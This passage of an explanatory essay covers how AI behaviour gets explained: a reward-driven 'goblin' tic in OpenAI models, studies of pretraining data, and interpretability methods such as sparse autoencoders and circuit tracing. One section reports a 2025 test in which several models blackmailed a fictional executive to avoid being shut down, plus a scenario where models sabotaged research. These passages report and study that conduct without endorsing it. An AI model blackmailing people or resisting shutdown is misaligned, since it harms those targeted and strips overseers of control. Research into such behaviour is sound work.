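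This reward applied only when the Nerdy prompt was present, so OpenAI still had to explain the goblins that appeared without it. It tracked mentions during training and found that they rose by nearly the same relative proportion with and without the prompt. Two unrelated causes would be unlikely to produce such similar increases, so the finding is evidence against a separate source of goblins elsewhere in the training. It is weaker evidence against a shared cause, such as another reward that applied in both conditions. The finding is also hard to reconcile with the chart, where mentions rose fortyfold under Nerdy but less than doubled under the default personality. The chart measures something different, because it compares finished models on users' own requests instead of following one model during training, but OpenAI doesn't explain the discrepancy.

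Finally, OpenAI searched the examples that GPT-5.5 had learned to imitate in fine-tuning. Many mentioned goblins and gremlins, and the search revealed that several other creatures were also tics, though most mentions of frogs were legitimate. Developers often reuse a model's own answers as fine-tuning examples, so OpenAI proposes a feedback loop in which the reward makes the model mention creatures more often, some of those answers become training examples, and training on them makes the model even more likely to mention creatures. The search shows that this loop was possible, but not how much it contributed.

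When OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026, goblin mentions in GPT-5.4 dropped, so its prompt had been bringing out many of them. But the prompt can't be the whole explanation, because GPT-5.5 never had a Nerdy personality and mentioned goblins more than GPT-5.4 did. GPT-5.5 had started training before OpenAI found the cause.

For later training, OpenAI removed the reward and also filtered creature words such as "goblin" out of the data. Making both changes is a sensible way to fix the habit, but if the model stops overusing these words, nobody will know which change was responsible. OpenAI does not report training the same model with and without the reward. The reward is still very probably a cause, since it favoured these words in the setting where they became most common.

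### Why creatures, and how did they spread?

OpenAI does not explain why the reward favoured goblins rather than, say, wizards or robots. The published parts of the Nerdy prompt do not mention creatures. Reinforcement learning can only strengthen what the model already writes occasionally, so the first goblins must have come from an earlier stage, which OpenAI has not identified.

OpenAI also doesn't say what inside the model carried the habit from one context to another. Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026) suggest a possible mechanism in *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, based on two small open models. They fine-tuned the models on answers that all mentioned goblins, using one system prompt per training run, and then counted how often goblins appeared under other prompts. One of the training prompts was the opening sentence of OpenAI's Nerdy prompt.

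When the training prompt described a distinctive persona, the habit hardly spread to other prompts. On average over three such personas, the models mentioned goblins in 63.8 per cent of answers under the training prompt and 0.4 per cent under other prompts. When Zhao and colleagues first trained the models on goblins without a system prompt, the same persona training led to rates of 72.8 per cent under the training prompt and 68.0 per cent under other prompts. The first round alone had produced a rate of 46.4 per cent under other prompts, so the persona training added about 22 percentage points there, although it had almost no effect there on its own.

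Zhao and colleagues propose that a model's default persona, the helpful assistant it presents when it has no special instructions, also influences how it behaves under other personas. A habit should therefore spread if training alters this shared default, and stay confined if training alters only a particular persona. To look for this difference inside the models, they overwrote activations in each fine-tuned model with those from the same model before fine-tuning. Where the habit had stayed confined, overwriting activations at the system prompt's tokens made it much weaker. Where it had spread, the tokens that mattered were those that open the assistant's reply, which are the same in every conversation.

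This fits OpenAI's account of a feedback loop quite well. If answers mentioning goblins had already been reused in ChatGPT's general training, further rewards under the Nerdy prompt could have made goblins more common under other prompts too. But the small models imitated answers that always contained a goblin, whereas ChatGPT's habit began with rewards. OpenAI's account also includes no comparable test on ChatGPT.

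### Blackmail in a fictional company

In 2025 Anthropic tested 16 models from several developers in a fictional company. Each model played an assistant with access to the company's email. The emails showed that an executive was about to shut the model down and that he was having an affair. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash each tried to blackmail him in 96 per cent of runs, and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 did so in 80 per cent.

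Anthropic wrote the scenario to make blackmail look like the only option. For example, colleagues had already failed to change Kyle's mind, and the chief executive was unreachable. The model did not misbehave when it faced neither a threat of replacement nor a conflict between its goals and the company's. Models from different developers produced similar results, which suggests that a mistake peculiar to Anthropic's training is not the whole explanation, although all the models faced the same contrived scenario.

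Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, considered three hypotheses about why Claude 4 models did this:

- Anthropic's training in good behaviour was accidentally encouraging it.
- It was a side effect of other training, such as training for capabilities.
- The safety training had gaps, and in situations it didn't cover, the model fell back on what it had learned in pretraining.

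They concluded that the gaps were largely responsible. Most of the safety training at the time was ordinary chat, without tools such as an email account, so it had not prepared the model to act on its own.

Part of the evidence comes from a scaled-down version of Anthropic's post-training, the stages that follow pretraining. *Teaching Claude why*, Anthropic's shorter post about the same research, reports that the company ran this version on a smaller model, using mainly safety data. The rate of misaligned behaviour, meaning behaviour that goes against what the developers intend, fell slightly and levelled off early. If the safety training had been encouraging blackmail, the rate should have risen. But the run provides little evidence about training for capabilities, which it mostly left out. Kutasov and colleagues also followed several models through reinforcement learning, but only on tasks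 aimed at harmlessness. These tests are therefore weaker evidence against the side-effect hypothesis than they appear to be.

Kutasov and colleagues also changed the AI's name in a related scenario, where the model could sabotage cancer research. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved much more when the AI in the story was not called Claude. They take this as a sign that the model had partly detached from the character that safety training had shaped. That seems reasonable, but it doesn't tell us where the bad behaviour came from, because a tendency from capability training could also appear once the effect of safety training weakened.

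To test the role of pretraining more directly, they took a model that had only been pretrained and trained it further on 14 million tokens of fiction about AIs behaving well. They then gave this model and a comparison model that hadn't seen the stories the same generic chat training. The model trained on the stories misbehaved significantly less, although the stories were not specifically about blackmail. In a larger experiment, they combined stories with documents about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave. This reduced the blackmail rate from 65 to 19 per cent.

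Kutasov and colleagues first tried the most obvious remedy, training on about 10,000 generated transcripts (30 million tokens) in which an assistant faced a dilemma much like the test and did not misbehave. This lowered the average misalignment rate over three tests surprisingly little, from 22 to 15 per cent. They then had a model write the responses with an added instruction, such as to think carefully about its role and act transparently, and deleted the instruction before training. The new responses contained more reasoning about ethics, and training on the best set lowered the rate to about 3 per cent. The results were similar when every dataset had 8,000 transcripts, so the amount of data doesn't explain the difference.

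Increasing this dataset to about 85 million tokens reduced the rate to about 1 per cent. Kutasov and colleagues achieved the same improvement with just 3 million tokens of conversations in which a user faced an ethical dilemma and the assistant gave thoughtful advice. These conversations look very different from the tests, so the model is unlikely to have merely learned to recognise a test and behave well in it. Claude Sonnet 4.5, by contrast, trained on dilemmas that resembled the tests. It almost never blackmailed anyone, but it misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had not trained on such dilemmas.

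### Does the cure reveal the cause?

Kutasov and colleagues wrote that Claude "most likely" learned its expectations of AIs from science fiction. Anthropic itself made a stronger claim in a post on X. Palat, in *Claude blackmail threats linked to 'evil AI' narratives online, Anthropic says*, quotes the company as believing that the "original source" was internet text portraying AI as evil and interested in self-preservation. The Next Web later simplified the claim in its headline, *Anthropic says Claude learned to blackmail by reading stories about evil AI* (2026), which has no hedge about the cause, although the article expresses doubt that the explanation is complete.

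The experiments support the weaker claim that pretraining was important. They don't single out stories about evil AI, because adding a remedy and removing a suspected cause are different interventions:

effect of the remedy = P(blackmail with evil-AI text) − P(blackmail with evil-AI text and good-AI stories)

effect of the suspected cause = P(blackmail with evil-AI text) − P(blackmail without evil-AI text)

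Anthropic measured the effect of the remedy, but its claim is about the effect of the suspected cause. Paracetamol lowers a fever whatever infection produced it, so its success doesn't show that a lack of paracetamol caused the fever.

The comments on *Anthropic's focus on hyperstition*, a critical post on the forum LessWrong, include two other explanations that fit the same results. ("Hyperstition" here means that writing about misaligned AI helps to bring it about.) Encouraged by heavy hints in the plot, the model may have drawn on the many stories in which people blackmail each other and played the part of the disgruntled employee. Alternatively, reinforcement learning may have given it a weak drive towards power. In either case, a large number of positive stories could have overwhelmed the original tendency.

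One reply is that Anthropic's inference is useful but not conclusive, because the stories still had an effect after further training. That lasting effect does make an origin in pretraining more plausible, but the disagreement is about which part of the pretraining text was responsible, and settling that requires removing the suspected text.

### Pretraining with and without writing about AI

Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) did this in *Alignment Pretraining* with models of 6.9 billion parameters. They pretrained each on about 550 billion tokens and varied only the text about AI. For one model, they used a list of blocked terms to filter out most discussion of AI, along with negative portrayals of other intelligent non-human beings. The filter flagged about 9 per cent of the main pretraining data, which they replaced with other text from the same collection. They trained two more models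 on the unfiltered text plus extra documents, about 1 per cent of the total, that showed AIs behaving badly for one model and well for the other.

The test consisted of 4,174 scenarios, each with two possible actions, one of them misaligned. The extra documents described situations like those in 2,671 of the scenarios. Tice and colleagues held back the other 1,503 to see whether any effect generalised. The table gives the percentage of misaligned choices before post-training.

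| Pretraining text | Scenarios like those in the extra documents | Held-back scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 45 | 40 |
| Most writing about AI removed | 31 | 22 |
| Documents about misaligned AI added | 51 | 40 |
| Documents about aligned AI added | 9 | 6 |

Removing the writing about AI reduced misaligned choices by 14 and 18 percentage points, so this text seems to have been a cause. It wasn't the only cause, because the filtered model still chose the misaligned action in 31 and 22 per cent of cases. The filter also removed neutral and technical writing about AI, so we can't attribute the whole reduction to stories about evil AI. Adding documents about misaligned AI had a small effect on the matching scenarios and none on the held-back ones.

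Adding documents about aligned AI had about twice the effect of removing writing about AI, so the size of a fix's effect is a poor measure of the size of the cause. Tice and colleagues also combined the two interventions by filtering the text and then adding documents about aligned AI. The result was comparable to adding those documents to unfiltered text. Since the results were similar with or without the suspected cause, we can't infer from the fix's success whether that cause contributed to the habit.

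Tice and colleagues presented the answers in both orders, so a model that always picked the first answer would score 50 per cent. The 45 per cent may therefore partly reflect a small model's confusion rather than a disposition to misbehave. They also had the resources for only one training run for each condition, so the error bars cover variation between prompts but not between random seeds. Choosing between two written options is also very different from deciding to send a blackmail email.

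After identical post-training, and with a system prompt asking for good behaviour, the unfiltered model made misaligned choices in 34 per cent of the matching scenarios, compared with 9 per cent for the model trained on aligned documents. But the model trained on extra documents about misaligned AI also ended up less misaligned than the unfiltered one. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make it easier for later training to target. If so, text that makes a pretrained model worse may make the finished one better, and developers can't determine why Claude blackmailed Kyle by studying pretrained models alone.

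The amount of training in a stage is also a poor guide to its importance. Tice and colleagues got most of the benefit of the aligned documents by adding them only in the last 1 per cent of training before post-training. This used about a tenth as many tokens of these documents as adding them throughout, and the final misalignment rate was 15.2 per cent instead of 13.2 per cent.

*Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (Baines, Bostock and colleagues, 2026) found an even greater imbalance in a model of about 110 billion parameters that had to choose crews for fictional trading ships. The researchers first trained the model on 190 million tokens of documents about dispatchers who followed a charter of rules, then fine-tuned it on 8,192 examples in which following the charter was also the most profitable choice. When the charter and profit later conflicted, the model followed the charter 90 per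 cent of the time. Replacing 164 of the examples with ones that favoured profit over the charter reduced this to 13 per cent. In conversation, the two versions of the model endorsed the charter at roughly equal rates, so asking them about their values would not have revealed the difference.

This somewhat supports the hypothesis that Claude's blackmail came from post-training, since a few badly chosen examples or rewards might have been enough. The comparison is imperfect because nothing else in the ship model's fine-tuning favoured the charter over profit, whereas Claude's training included a lot of data that discouraged harmful behaviour. An audit like OpenAI's would be a good way to find out. Anthropic could compare the rewards for ruthless and scrupulous answers to the same tasks from Claude 4's reinforcement learning.

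## How do a model's internal circuits explain what it does?

OpenAI traced the goblins to a reward but did not find out what inside ChatGPT produces them. Mechanistic interpretability studies what happens inside trained models, and philosophers usually describe its aim in terms of mechanisms. Machamer, Darden and Craver, in *Thinking About Mechanisms* (2000), define these as "entities and activities organized such that they are productive of regular changes". When a nerve cell fires, the entities include its membrane, its ion channels and the ions. The activities are the channels opening and closing and the ions flowing through them. The organisation matters too, because the same channels loose in a dish would not produce a signal.

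Philosophers developed this idea largely through case studies of twentieth-century biology, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mechanisms in Science*. It suits neural networks because their organisation comes from training rather than from a programmer. Kästner and Crook, in *Explaining AI Through Mechanistic Interpretability*, argue that researchers should therefore study complex AI systems much as biologists study organisms, by breaking a behaviour down into sub-tasks, looking for the parts that carry out each one, and manipulating those parts to check.

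For example, CLIP, a model that matches images with text, classified an apple as a phone when someone stuck a label reading "phone" on it. Highlighting the label as the important part of the picture doesn't explain why CLIP relied on it. Researchers then found neurons in CLIP that respond both to pictures of a thing and to its written name. This explains the mistake and lets us predict similar ones.

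In *Interventionist Methods for Interpreting Deep Neural Networks*, Millière and Buckner warn against relying on probes, small classifiers that researchers train to read some property of the text from a model's activations. A probe can find information that the model doesn't use. Similarly, if you throw wooden letters into a pond, a good enough decoder might recover the word from the ripples, but the pond doesn't use the word. To find out what a model uses, we have to intervene on its internal states and see whether its behavior changes.

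Most researchers now look for mechanisms in the form of circuits. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) notes that there are alternatives, and that in the 1990s researchers described small networks as machines that step through a fixed list of states as they read a sentence.

### Finding features with sparse autoencoders

A language model's layers consist mainly of attention heads, which move information from one token to another, and MLP blocks (multilayer perceptrons), which process the information at each token. Both add their results to the residual stream, a running list of numbers for each token that later components read. The neurons inside the MLP blocks are the obvious smaller parts to study, but many of them respond to several unrelated things. One likely reason is superposition, in which a model represents more concepts than it has neurons by spreading each concept over many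 of them.

For example, two neurons can represent three concepts if each concept has its own direction in the plane: (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). When only the first concept is present, the two activations are (1, 0). To measure each concept, we multiply each activation by the matching entry of the concept's direction, add the products and replace a negative total with zero. This correctly gives 1 for the first concept and 0 for the others. If the first two concepts are present together, the activations are (0.5, 0.87), and we get 0.5 for each of them instead of 1. Superposition therefore works well only when few concepts are present at a time.

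A sparse autoencoder is a small separate network that researchers train to recover such directions. It turns a list of activations, *x*, into a much longer list of feature values, *f*, and then reconstructs the activations from the features:

*f* = max(0, *Wx* + *b*)

*x̂* = *Vf* + *c*

Training adjusts *W*, *V*, *b* and *c* to minimise

|*x* − *x̂*|² + *λ* Σ *f*ᵢ

The first term penalises poor reconstruction. The second penalises feature activity, so that only a few features are active on any one token, and *λ* sets the balance between the two. Each column of *V* is the direction of one feature, and its length is fixed because training could otherwise reduce the penalty just by shrinking *f* and enlarging *V*. Researchers then read the passages on which a feature is most active and give it a label, such as "Texas", which is their interpretation and can be wrong.

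### Testing a component by patching it

Even a well-labelled feature may play no part in the behaviour we want to explain. Researchers test whether it does by overwriting activations, which is called activation patching. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) describes the method as three runs. The first uses a clean prompt, and the second uses an altered prompt that lacks the relevant information. In the third, the researcher swaps a single component's activations between the two.

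Suppose that the clean prompt is "the capital of the state containing Dallas is", and that the altered prompt has "Oakland" in place of "Dallas". We measure the gap between the model's scores for "Austin" and "Sacramento" before it converts scores to probabilities. With invented numbers, the gap is 3 on the clean prompt and −3 on the altered one. We then run the altered prompt again, but overwrite one component's activations with those from the clean run, and the gap becomes 1.5. The share of the difference that this component restores is

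(1.5 − (−3)) / (3 − (−3)) = 4.5 / 6 = 75%

The percentage restored depends on the measure. If we consider only these two words, the gaps correspond to probabilities for "Austin" of about 95, 5 and 82 per cent, so the same component restores 85 per cent of the difference in probability.

Copying clean activations into the altered run tests whether a component is sufficient to restore the answer, while copying altered activations into the clean run tests whether it is necessary. The results can differ. If two attention heads carry the same information and either is enough, restoring one brings back the answer, but corrupting one changes nothing. If the model needs both heads, restoring one does nothing, but corrupting one removes the answer. An investigator who runs only one of these tests can easily miss important components.

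To find a whole circuit, researchers treat the model as a network of components and connections and look for a small part that is enough to perform the task. GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model often used in this research, has about 32,500 connections. One automated method, ACDC, removes connections one at a time and restores any whose removal changes the output by more than a chosen amount. Faster methods use gradients to estimate these effects without removing each connection, much as influence functions estimate the effect of a training example without retraining.

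### Tracing the path from Dallas to Austin

An attribution graph maps how features influence one another, and eventually the output, on a single prompt. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) build one by first training a transcoder. It resembles a sparse autoencoder but predicts an MLP block's output from the block's input, so its features can stand in for the block's own calculation.

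The substitution is far from perfect. In a small 18-layer model, replacing all the MLP blocks left the most likely next token unchanged on only half of the test prompts. For each prompt they study, Ameisen and colleagues therefore add error terms that make up the difference exactly. They also hold the attention patterns, meaning how much each head draws on each earlier token, as they were in the original run. Each feature's input is then a simple sum of contributions from earlier features:

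contribution of *s* to *t* = activity of *s* × weight from *s* to *t*

If a "Texas" feature had an activity of 4 and a weight of 0.5 to a "say Austin" feature, it would contribute 2 to that feature. A graph of all these contributions can have millions of arrows even for a short prompt, so the team prunes it. They can typically remove nine-tenths of the points and lose only a fifth of the behaviour the graph accounts for. They then group similar features by hand.

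*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applied this method to Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. The model correctly completed "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". It could have memorised a similar sentence, or first worked out that the state is Texas. The graph contained a two-step path, in which "Dallas" features activated "Texas" features, and these combined with "say a capital" features to activate "say Austin". It also contained a direct path from "Dallas" to "say Austin".

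The graph describes a substitute for the model, so the team tested it on Claude itself. They inhibited each group of features by setting its activity to a negative multiple of the normal value. Inhibiting "Dallas" weakened "Texas" and "say Austin" but had little effect on "say a capital", and the model named other state capitals instead. Inhibiting "capital" weakened "say a capital" and left "Texas" largely unchanged. Inhibiting "say a capital" made the model complete the sentence with something other than a capital.

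In the most convincing test, the researchers suppressed the "Texas" features and activated "California" features found using a prompt about Oakland. Claude then answered "Sacramento". Damaging the model would be unlikely, by itself, to produce the capital of the state whose features they had activated. The experiment therefore explains well why the model said "Austin" rather than "Sacramento". It doesn't show how much the two-step path and the shortcut each contribute when nobody intervenes.

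A circuit graph does not always correctly predict the effect of an intervention. For 36 + 59, Ameisen and colleagues found that Claude 3.5 Haiku uses parallel paths, one for the last digit and others for the approximate size of the sum. When they suppressed the features for the final 6, the model answered 98, as if it had added 9 and 9 in the last column. By the same logic, suppressing the features for the final 9 should have given 92, but the model answered 91. It still seems likely that the paths are separate, since other interventions disrupted either the last digit or the size and left the other mostly intact, but the graph did not capture exactly how the model combines them.

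Lindsey and colleagues say their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that the cases they published are successes. The graphs also leave attention largely unexplained. They can show that information about Dallas reached the end of the prompt, but not why the attention heads moved it there.

### What counts as a mechanistic explanation?

The philosophical literature is useful here because researchers don't always agree on what they are looking for. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, propose four criteria for an explanation to count as mechanistic interpretability:

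- It is model-level, meaning that it explains the neural network and not the software around it, such as the procedure that samples words.
- It is ontic, meaning that it refers to things that really exist in the model and is not just a convenient story.
- It is causal-mechanistic, meaning that it sets out the steps by which causes inside the model lead to the output.
- It is falsifiable, meaning that an experiment could show it to be wrong.

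The Dallas explanation does fairly well on all four. OpenAI's explanation of the goblins is causal and falsifiable, but it describes the training rather than the steps inside the model.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi also distinguish two senses of faithfulness. An explanation is behaviourally faithful if it gives the same outputs as the model, and explanatorily faithful if its intermediate steps match the model's activations at each layer. A lookup table of cities and capitals could be behaviourally faithful to Claude on every prompt about Dallas, but it would have no step corresponding to Texas. Their account assumes that the model contains an ideal explanation of its own behaviour that researchers can extract, and they argue that this explanation is unique. They acknowledge that the field also depends on the conjecture that people can understand the algorithms neural networks learn, which they call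 the Principle of Explanatory Optimism.

Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, doubt that there is one correct way to divide up a model. Biologists study organs, cells and molecules, and none of these levels is the only real one. A similar choice arises with sparse autoencoders, where one feature may split into several more specific ones if the researcher allows more features. Researchers often take this to mean that they haven't found the true features yet. Williams and colleagues think the best division may depend on whether we want to control a model's outputs, understand how it generalises or detect deception.

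They also see a role for philosophy in clarifying concepts. "Feature" can mean a pattern inside the model or the thing in the world that the pattern represents. We can ask whether ChatGPT represents goblins separately from gremlins, which is a question about content, or whether it does so with one neuron or a direction across thousands, which is a question about what carries that content. Similarly, detecting deception from a model's internals requires an account of what deception is.

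Behavioural tests can help explain a model's mechanisms, though researchers often contrast them with mechanistic work because many different algorithms can produce the same outputs. Behavioural data show what needs explaining, and careful tests of edge cases and errors can rule out some possible mechanisms before anyone looks inside the model. For example, if a model handles the last digit and the size of a sum separately, we might expect many of its mistakes to have the correct last digit, which researchers can check with just a list of sums.

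### Several circuits for one behaviour

Experiments have cast doubt on the idea that each model contains a unique explanation of its behaviour. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a tiny network to compute XOR, which gives 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. One way to compute XOR is to check that at least one input is 1 and that they aren't both 1. Another is to check whether only the first input is 1 or only the second is. The network had just two hidden layers of three neurons each, so the researchers could try every possible circuit.

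Méloux and colleagues found 85 circuits that computed XOR perfectly on their own. On average, each had about 536 consistent interpretations in terms of logical steps. Many of the 85 presumably overlap, since adding a harmless connection to a working circuit makes another one. Starting from the algorithm didn't produce a single explanation either. The researchers took two candidate algorithms, looked for neurons that responded to interventions exactly as each algorithm's intermediate steps should, and found perfect matches for both. The number of explanations rose steeply in larger networks, although it fell when they trained a network on several tasks at once.

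In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) found something similar in GPT-2. The task was to complete sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary" rather than "John". After finding one circuit, they searched for another with a penalty for reusing the same connections. The two circuits had 1,158 and 1,289 connections, and each got every answer right with all other connections set to zero. The circuits shared only 96 connections, or 4.1 per cent of those found in either one. Only 11 connections appeared in all 20 circuits found this way, and only 20 connections were common to all the circuits found without the penalty.

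They also found three connections that gave 86.7 per cent accuracy with everything else switched off. Removing any one of these from the full model left its accuracy above 99 per cent, which they take as evidence that no single connection is indispensable. But removing any two reduced it to about 31 per cent. The three connections matter as a group, much as a set of training examples can matter when no single example does.

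Chen and colleagues think each circuit is causally relevant but is only one of many ways the model could do the task, so researchers shouldn't call it *the* mechanism. Part of the variety may come from their lenient test, which only required a circuit to rank the right name above the wrong one. With another search method, Edge Pruning, the least similar pair of circuits shared 6 per cent of their connections when the search targeted the right answer, and 34 per cent when it targeted the model's full set of output probabilities.

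Circuits that look different may instead be samples of one mechanism. Makou and colleagues extracted 75 circuits from five models with between 70 million and 1.4 billion parameters. The circuits were for a simple copying task, the kind performed by attention heads called induction heads, and the researchers varied how common the copied words were. Circuits for rare and common words looked different, but those for one group of words generally worked on the others too. In all but the smallest model, the connections shared across most word groups recovered at least 99 per cent of the circuits' performance. The researchers also swapped internal activations between rare and common words and found them interchangeable. To check that their tests could detect a real difference, they trained small models to use two different rules, and the tests distinguished them.

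It's not obvious why Makou and colleagues found a large common core and Chen and colleagues did not. The tasks differed, and Chen and colleagues counted only connections that appeared in all 20 circuits, most of which came from searches designed to avoid overlap. Makou and colleagues recommend extracting a circuit several times, keeping the connections found in most runs, and testing each circuit on inputs that weren't used to find it. This should be routine, since it takes much less work than publishing a detailed account of connections that a second search would not find.

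The remaining variety matters more for some questions than for others. Two circuits that share few connections could both go from Dallas to Texas to Austin, and that explanation would satisfy most people who ask why Claude said "Austin". The XOR result is more worrying because the rival explanations involved different steps. Méloux and colleagues point out that someone who only wants to predict or control the network can use either. But if the two sets of steps would lead to different answers on new inputs, choosing the wrong one matters in practice.

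### Interventions that create unnatural states

An intervention can also change a model's behaviour through a route the model doesn't normally use. Setting a component to zero is the crudest example, since its activations may never be near zero in ordinary use. A circuit that still produces the answer when everything else is set to zero might therefore not be what produces it in the intact model.

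A subtler version can arise even with values from real prompts. Suppose one neuron is 1 for Texas and −1 for California but has no connection to the output. A second neuron affects the output but is 0 for both states. Neither neuron explains why the model says "Austin" rather than "Sacramento". Suppose a researcher then patches a direction that combines the two neurons equally. On the Dallas prompt, this changes their activations from (1, 0) to (0, −1). The second neuron now has a value it never takes in normal use, and the answer may change. The researcher could wrongly conclude that the model stores the state in that direction.

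Méloux and colleagues describe a dispute over this problem. In 2023 Makelov and colleagues argued that such interventions can activate dormant pathways and so mislead researchers about the mechanism. Wu and colleagues replied in 2024 that the resulting explanation can still be useful for predicting and manipulating the model. Their reply reasonably defends using the explanation to steer the model's outputs, but not to claim how the model works without intervention. In the two-neuron example, patching each neuron separately would reveal the mistake, because neither change would have any effect.

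This objection partly applies to the Dallas experiments. Claude's features never take negative values in normal use, and the "California" features do not normally accompany the word "Dallas". The team also had to inject features more strongly when the replacement was not a US state, which suggests those features fitted the existing circuit less well. For California, the model gave a specific and correct answer, so a dormant pathway is an unlikely explanation, though still a possible one.

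### Patterns in random networks

In 2009 researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and found "activity" that seemed to track the people's emotions. They had run so many statistical tests that some came out positive by chance. Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues argue in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) that interpretability has a similar problem. For example, other researchers have found that sparse autoencoders can recover apparently interpretable features from language models with random weights, which have learned nothing.

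This is less mysterious than it sounds, because the input text has structure of its own and some of it survives random processing. But it means that a list of sensible-looking features is weak evidence about what training has produced. Méloux and colleagues propose repeating the analysis on *B* copies of the network with random weights and calculating

*p* = (1 + number of random copies that score at least as well) / (*B* + 1)

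A small *p* means that random networks rarely give such a good result. One test compared probes on BERT, an older language model, with probes on 20 copies with random weights. Probes for whether a film review was positive did much better than guessing at every layer, but they didn't do significantly better than probes on the random copies at any layer. For parts of speech, such as noun or verb, probes did significantly better than on the random copies only in the middle layers. In another model, Pythia-160m, probes for the location of places did better in the final layers than in copies whose layers had random weights.

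With only 20 random copies, the smallest possible *p* is 1/21, or about 0.048. If even one copy does as well as the trained model, *p* rises to 0.095 and the result misses the usual threshold of 0.05. The negative results for film reviews may partly reflect this weak test, especially since the trained model's advantage grew in later layers. Using more random copies would make the test stronger.

Intervention experiments can also mislead, because a sufficiently flexible search can match an algorithm even to a random network's activations. The Dallas experiment is harder to dismiss this way, since a random network would have no tendency to name the right capital. Lindsey and colleagues also labelled and grouped their features before measuring the effects of changing them. They had more freedom in other choices. In *Circuit Tracing*, for instance, the team chose the range of layers for each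 intervention in the acronym example by looking for the largest effect on the answer.

Méloux and colleagues consider the comparison with random networks a very weak test, and want researchers to treat explanations as statistical estimates. A researcher would first specify which questions about the model the explanation should answer, what kinds of explanation are allowed, and how to measure errors. Researchers could choose differently, but once they had chosen, the data would determine how well each explanation did. The researcher would then report the range of explanations that fit about equally well, as a medical trial reports a confidence interval. For GPT-2's circuits, that range would be very wide if the explanation had to list individual connections, and might be much narrower if it only had to list the main steps. Méloux and colleagues also recommend pre-registration, which means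 publishing the planned analysis before seeing the results, so that researchers can't afterwards choose the layer or measure that makes their explanation look best.

Random weights are also a poor baseline for many questions people ask about chatbots. To explain why GPT-5.4 mentions goblins more than GPT-5.2 did, researchers would need to compare the two models' circuits.

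## What does the course of training explain that data and circuits do not?

Training data rarely determine exactly which model training produces. Many settings of the weights can fit the data equally well and still behave differently on inputs that the data didn't cover. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) calls a training procedure underspecified if it can return many models that do about equally well on held-out data, which come from the same source as the training data but weren't used in training.

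A toy model with two weights shows how this happens. It predicts *y* as *ax*₁ + *bx*₂, and in every training example *x*₁, *x*₂ and *y* are equal. Any two weights that add to 1 fit these examples perfectly. Because the two inputs are always equal, gradient descent changes *a* and *b* by the same amount at every step, so the difference between them never changes. If *a* starts at 0.6 and *b* at 0, training ends with *a* at 0.8 and *b* at 0.2. If *a* starts at 0 and *b* at 0.6, it ends with *a* at 0.2 and *b* at 0.8. On a new input with *x*₁ = 1 and *x*₂ = 0, the first model outputs 0.8 and the second 0.2.

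The data explain why the weights add up to 1. Looking inside the first model would correctly show that it relies mostly on *x*₁. To explain why it relies on *x*₁ rather than *x*₂, we also need to know the initial weights and how training changed them.

Models can also fail on new inputs because of the data alone. D'Amour and colleagues mention a program for diagnosing skin lesions that relied heavily on the ink doctors had drawn around suspicious ones. The ink helped predict the training labels, so any model that fitted those labels as well as possible would have used it. Retraining with another seed shouldn't help here. But if models trained with different seeds fail in different ways, the data can't be the whole explanation.

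### Same data, different seeds

In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) fine-tuned the language model BERT 100 times to judge whether one sentence follows from another. All 100 runs began with the same pretrained weights and differed only in the order of the examples and the random starting weights of a small classifier on top.

Every model scored between 83.6 and 84.8 per cent on ordinary test questions, but accuracy ranged from 0 to 66 per cent when McCoy and colleagues asked questions such as whether "the doctor visited the lawyer" implies "the lawyer visited the doctor". A model gets all of these questions wrong if it assumes that a sentence implies any other sentence made of the same words. Even the best model was not far above the 50 per cent expected from guessing, so a lucky random seed weakened this shortcut without giving the model a good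 grasp of grammar.

The seed can matter just as much in pretraining. In *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization*, Yang and Park (2026) pretrained 278 small models on statements about 5,175 cities, such as the distance between two of them. Each city appeared only as a code, so a model had to infer the cities' locations from the statements. Yang and Park then fine-tuned each model to calculate the angle between two lines joining cities. In the fine-tuning examples, the four cities were either all in the Americas or all elsewhere, and the test mixed the two groups.

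The final pretraining losses were all within 5 per cent of one another, but accuracy on the mixed test ranged from 7 to 50 per cent. Only 15 models scored 30 per cent or more. Picking models by pretraining loss would hardly have helped to find them, because only 2 of the 27 models with the lowest loss were among those 15. There is also little reason to credit the starting weights or the data order alone. When Yang and Park combined the starting weights of some runs with the data orders of others, a run's original score did not predict how well its weights did with other orders or how well its order did with other weights.

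The seeds seem to have affected generalisation through the models' internal maps of the cities. Yang and Park took two models that generalised badly and trained them further so that their activations resembled those of a good model. After fine-tuning, the two models scored 27 and 28 per cent on the mixed test. Training them to imitate the good model's outputs instead left them at about 7 per cent. This is strong evidence that the seed's effect passes through the mechanism, although Yang and Park could not find a property of the map that reliably predicts how well a model will generalise. They partly reproduced the result in Pythia, a family of ordinary language models, where copying activations from a strong seed raised the worst of ten seeds from 22 to 40 per cent on questions that combine two facts.

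Data still affect how likely each outcome is. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, trained small models to turn statements into questions. The examples of this task all fitted two different rules. The wrong rule moves the first auxiliary verb to the front, so "The dog that can swim has barked" becomes "Can the dog that swim has barked?" The correct rule moves the main clause's auxiliary and gives "Has the dog that can swim barked?" Other sentences in the training data made the models more likely to learn one rule or the other.

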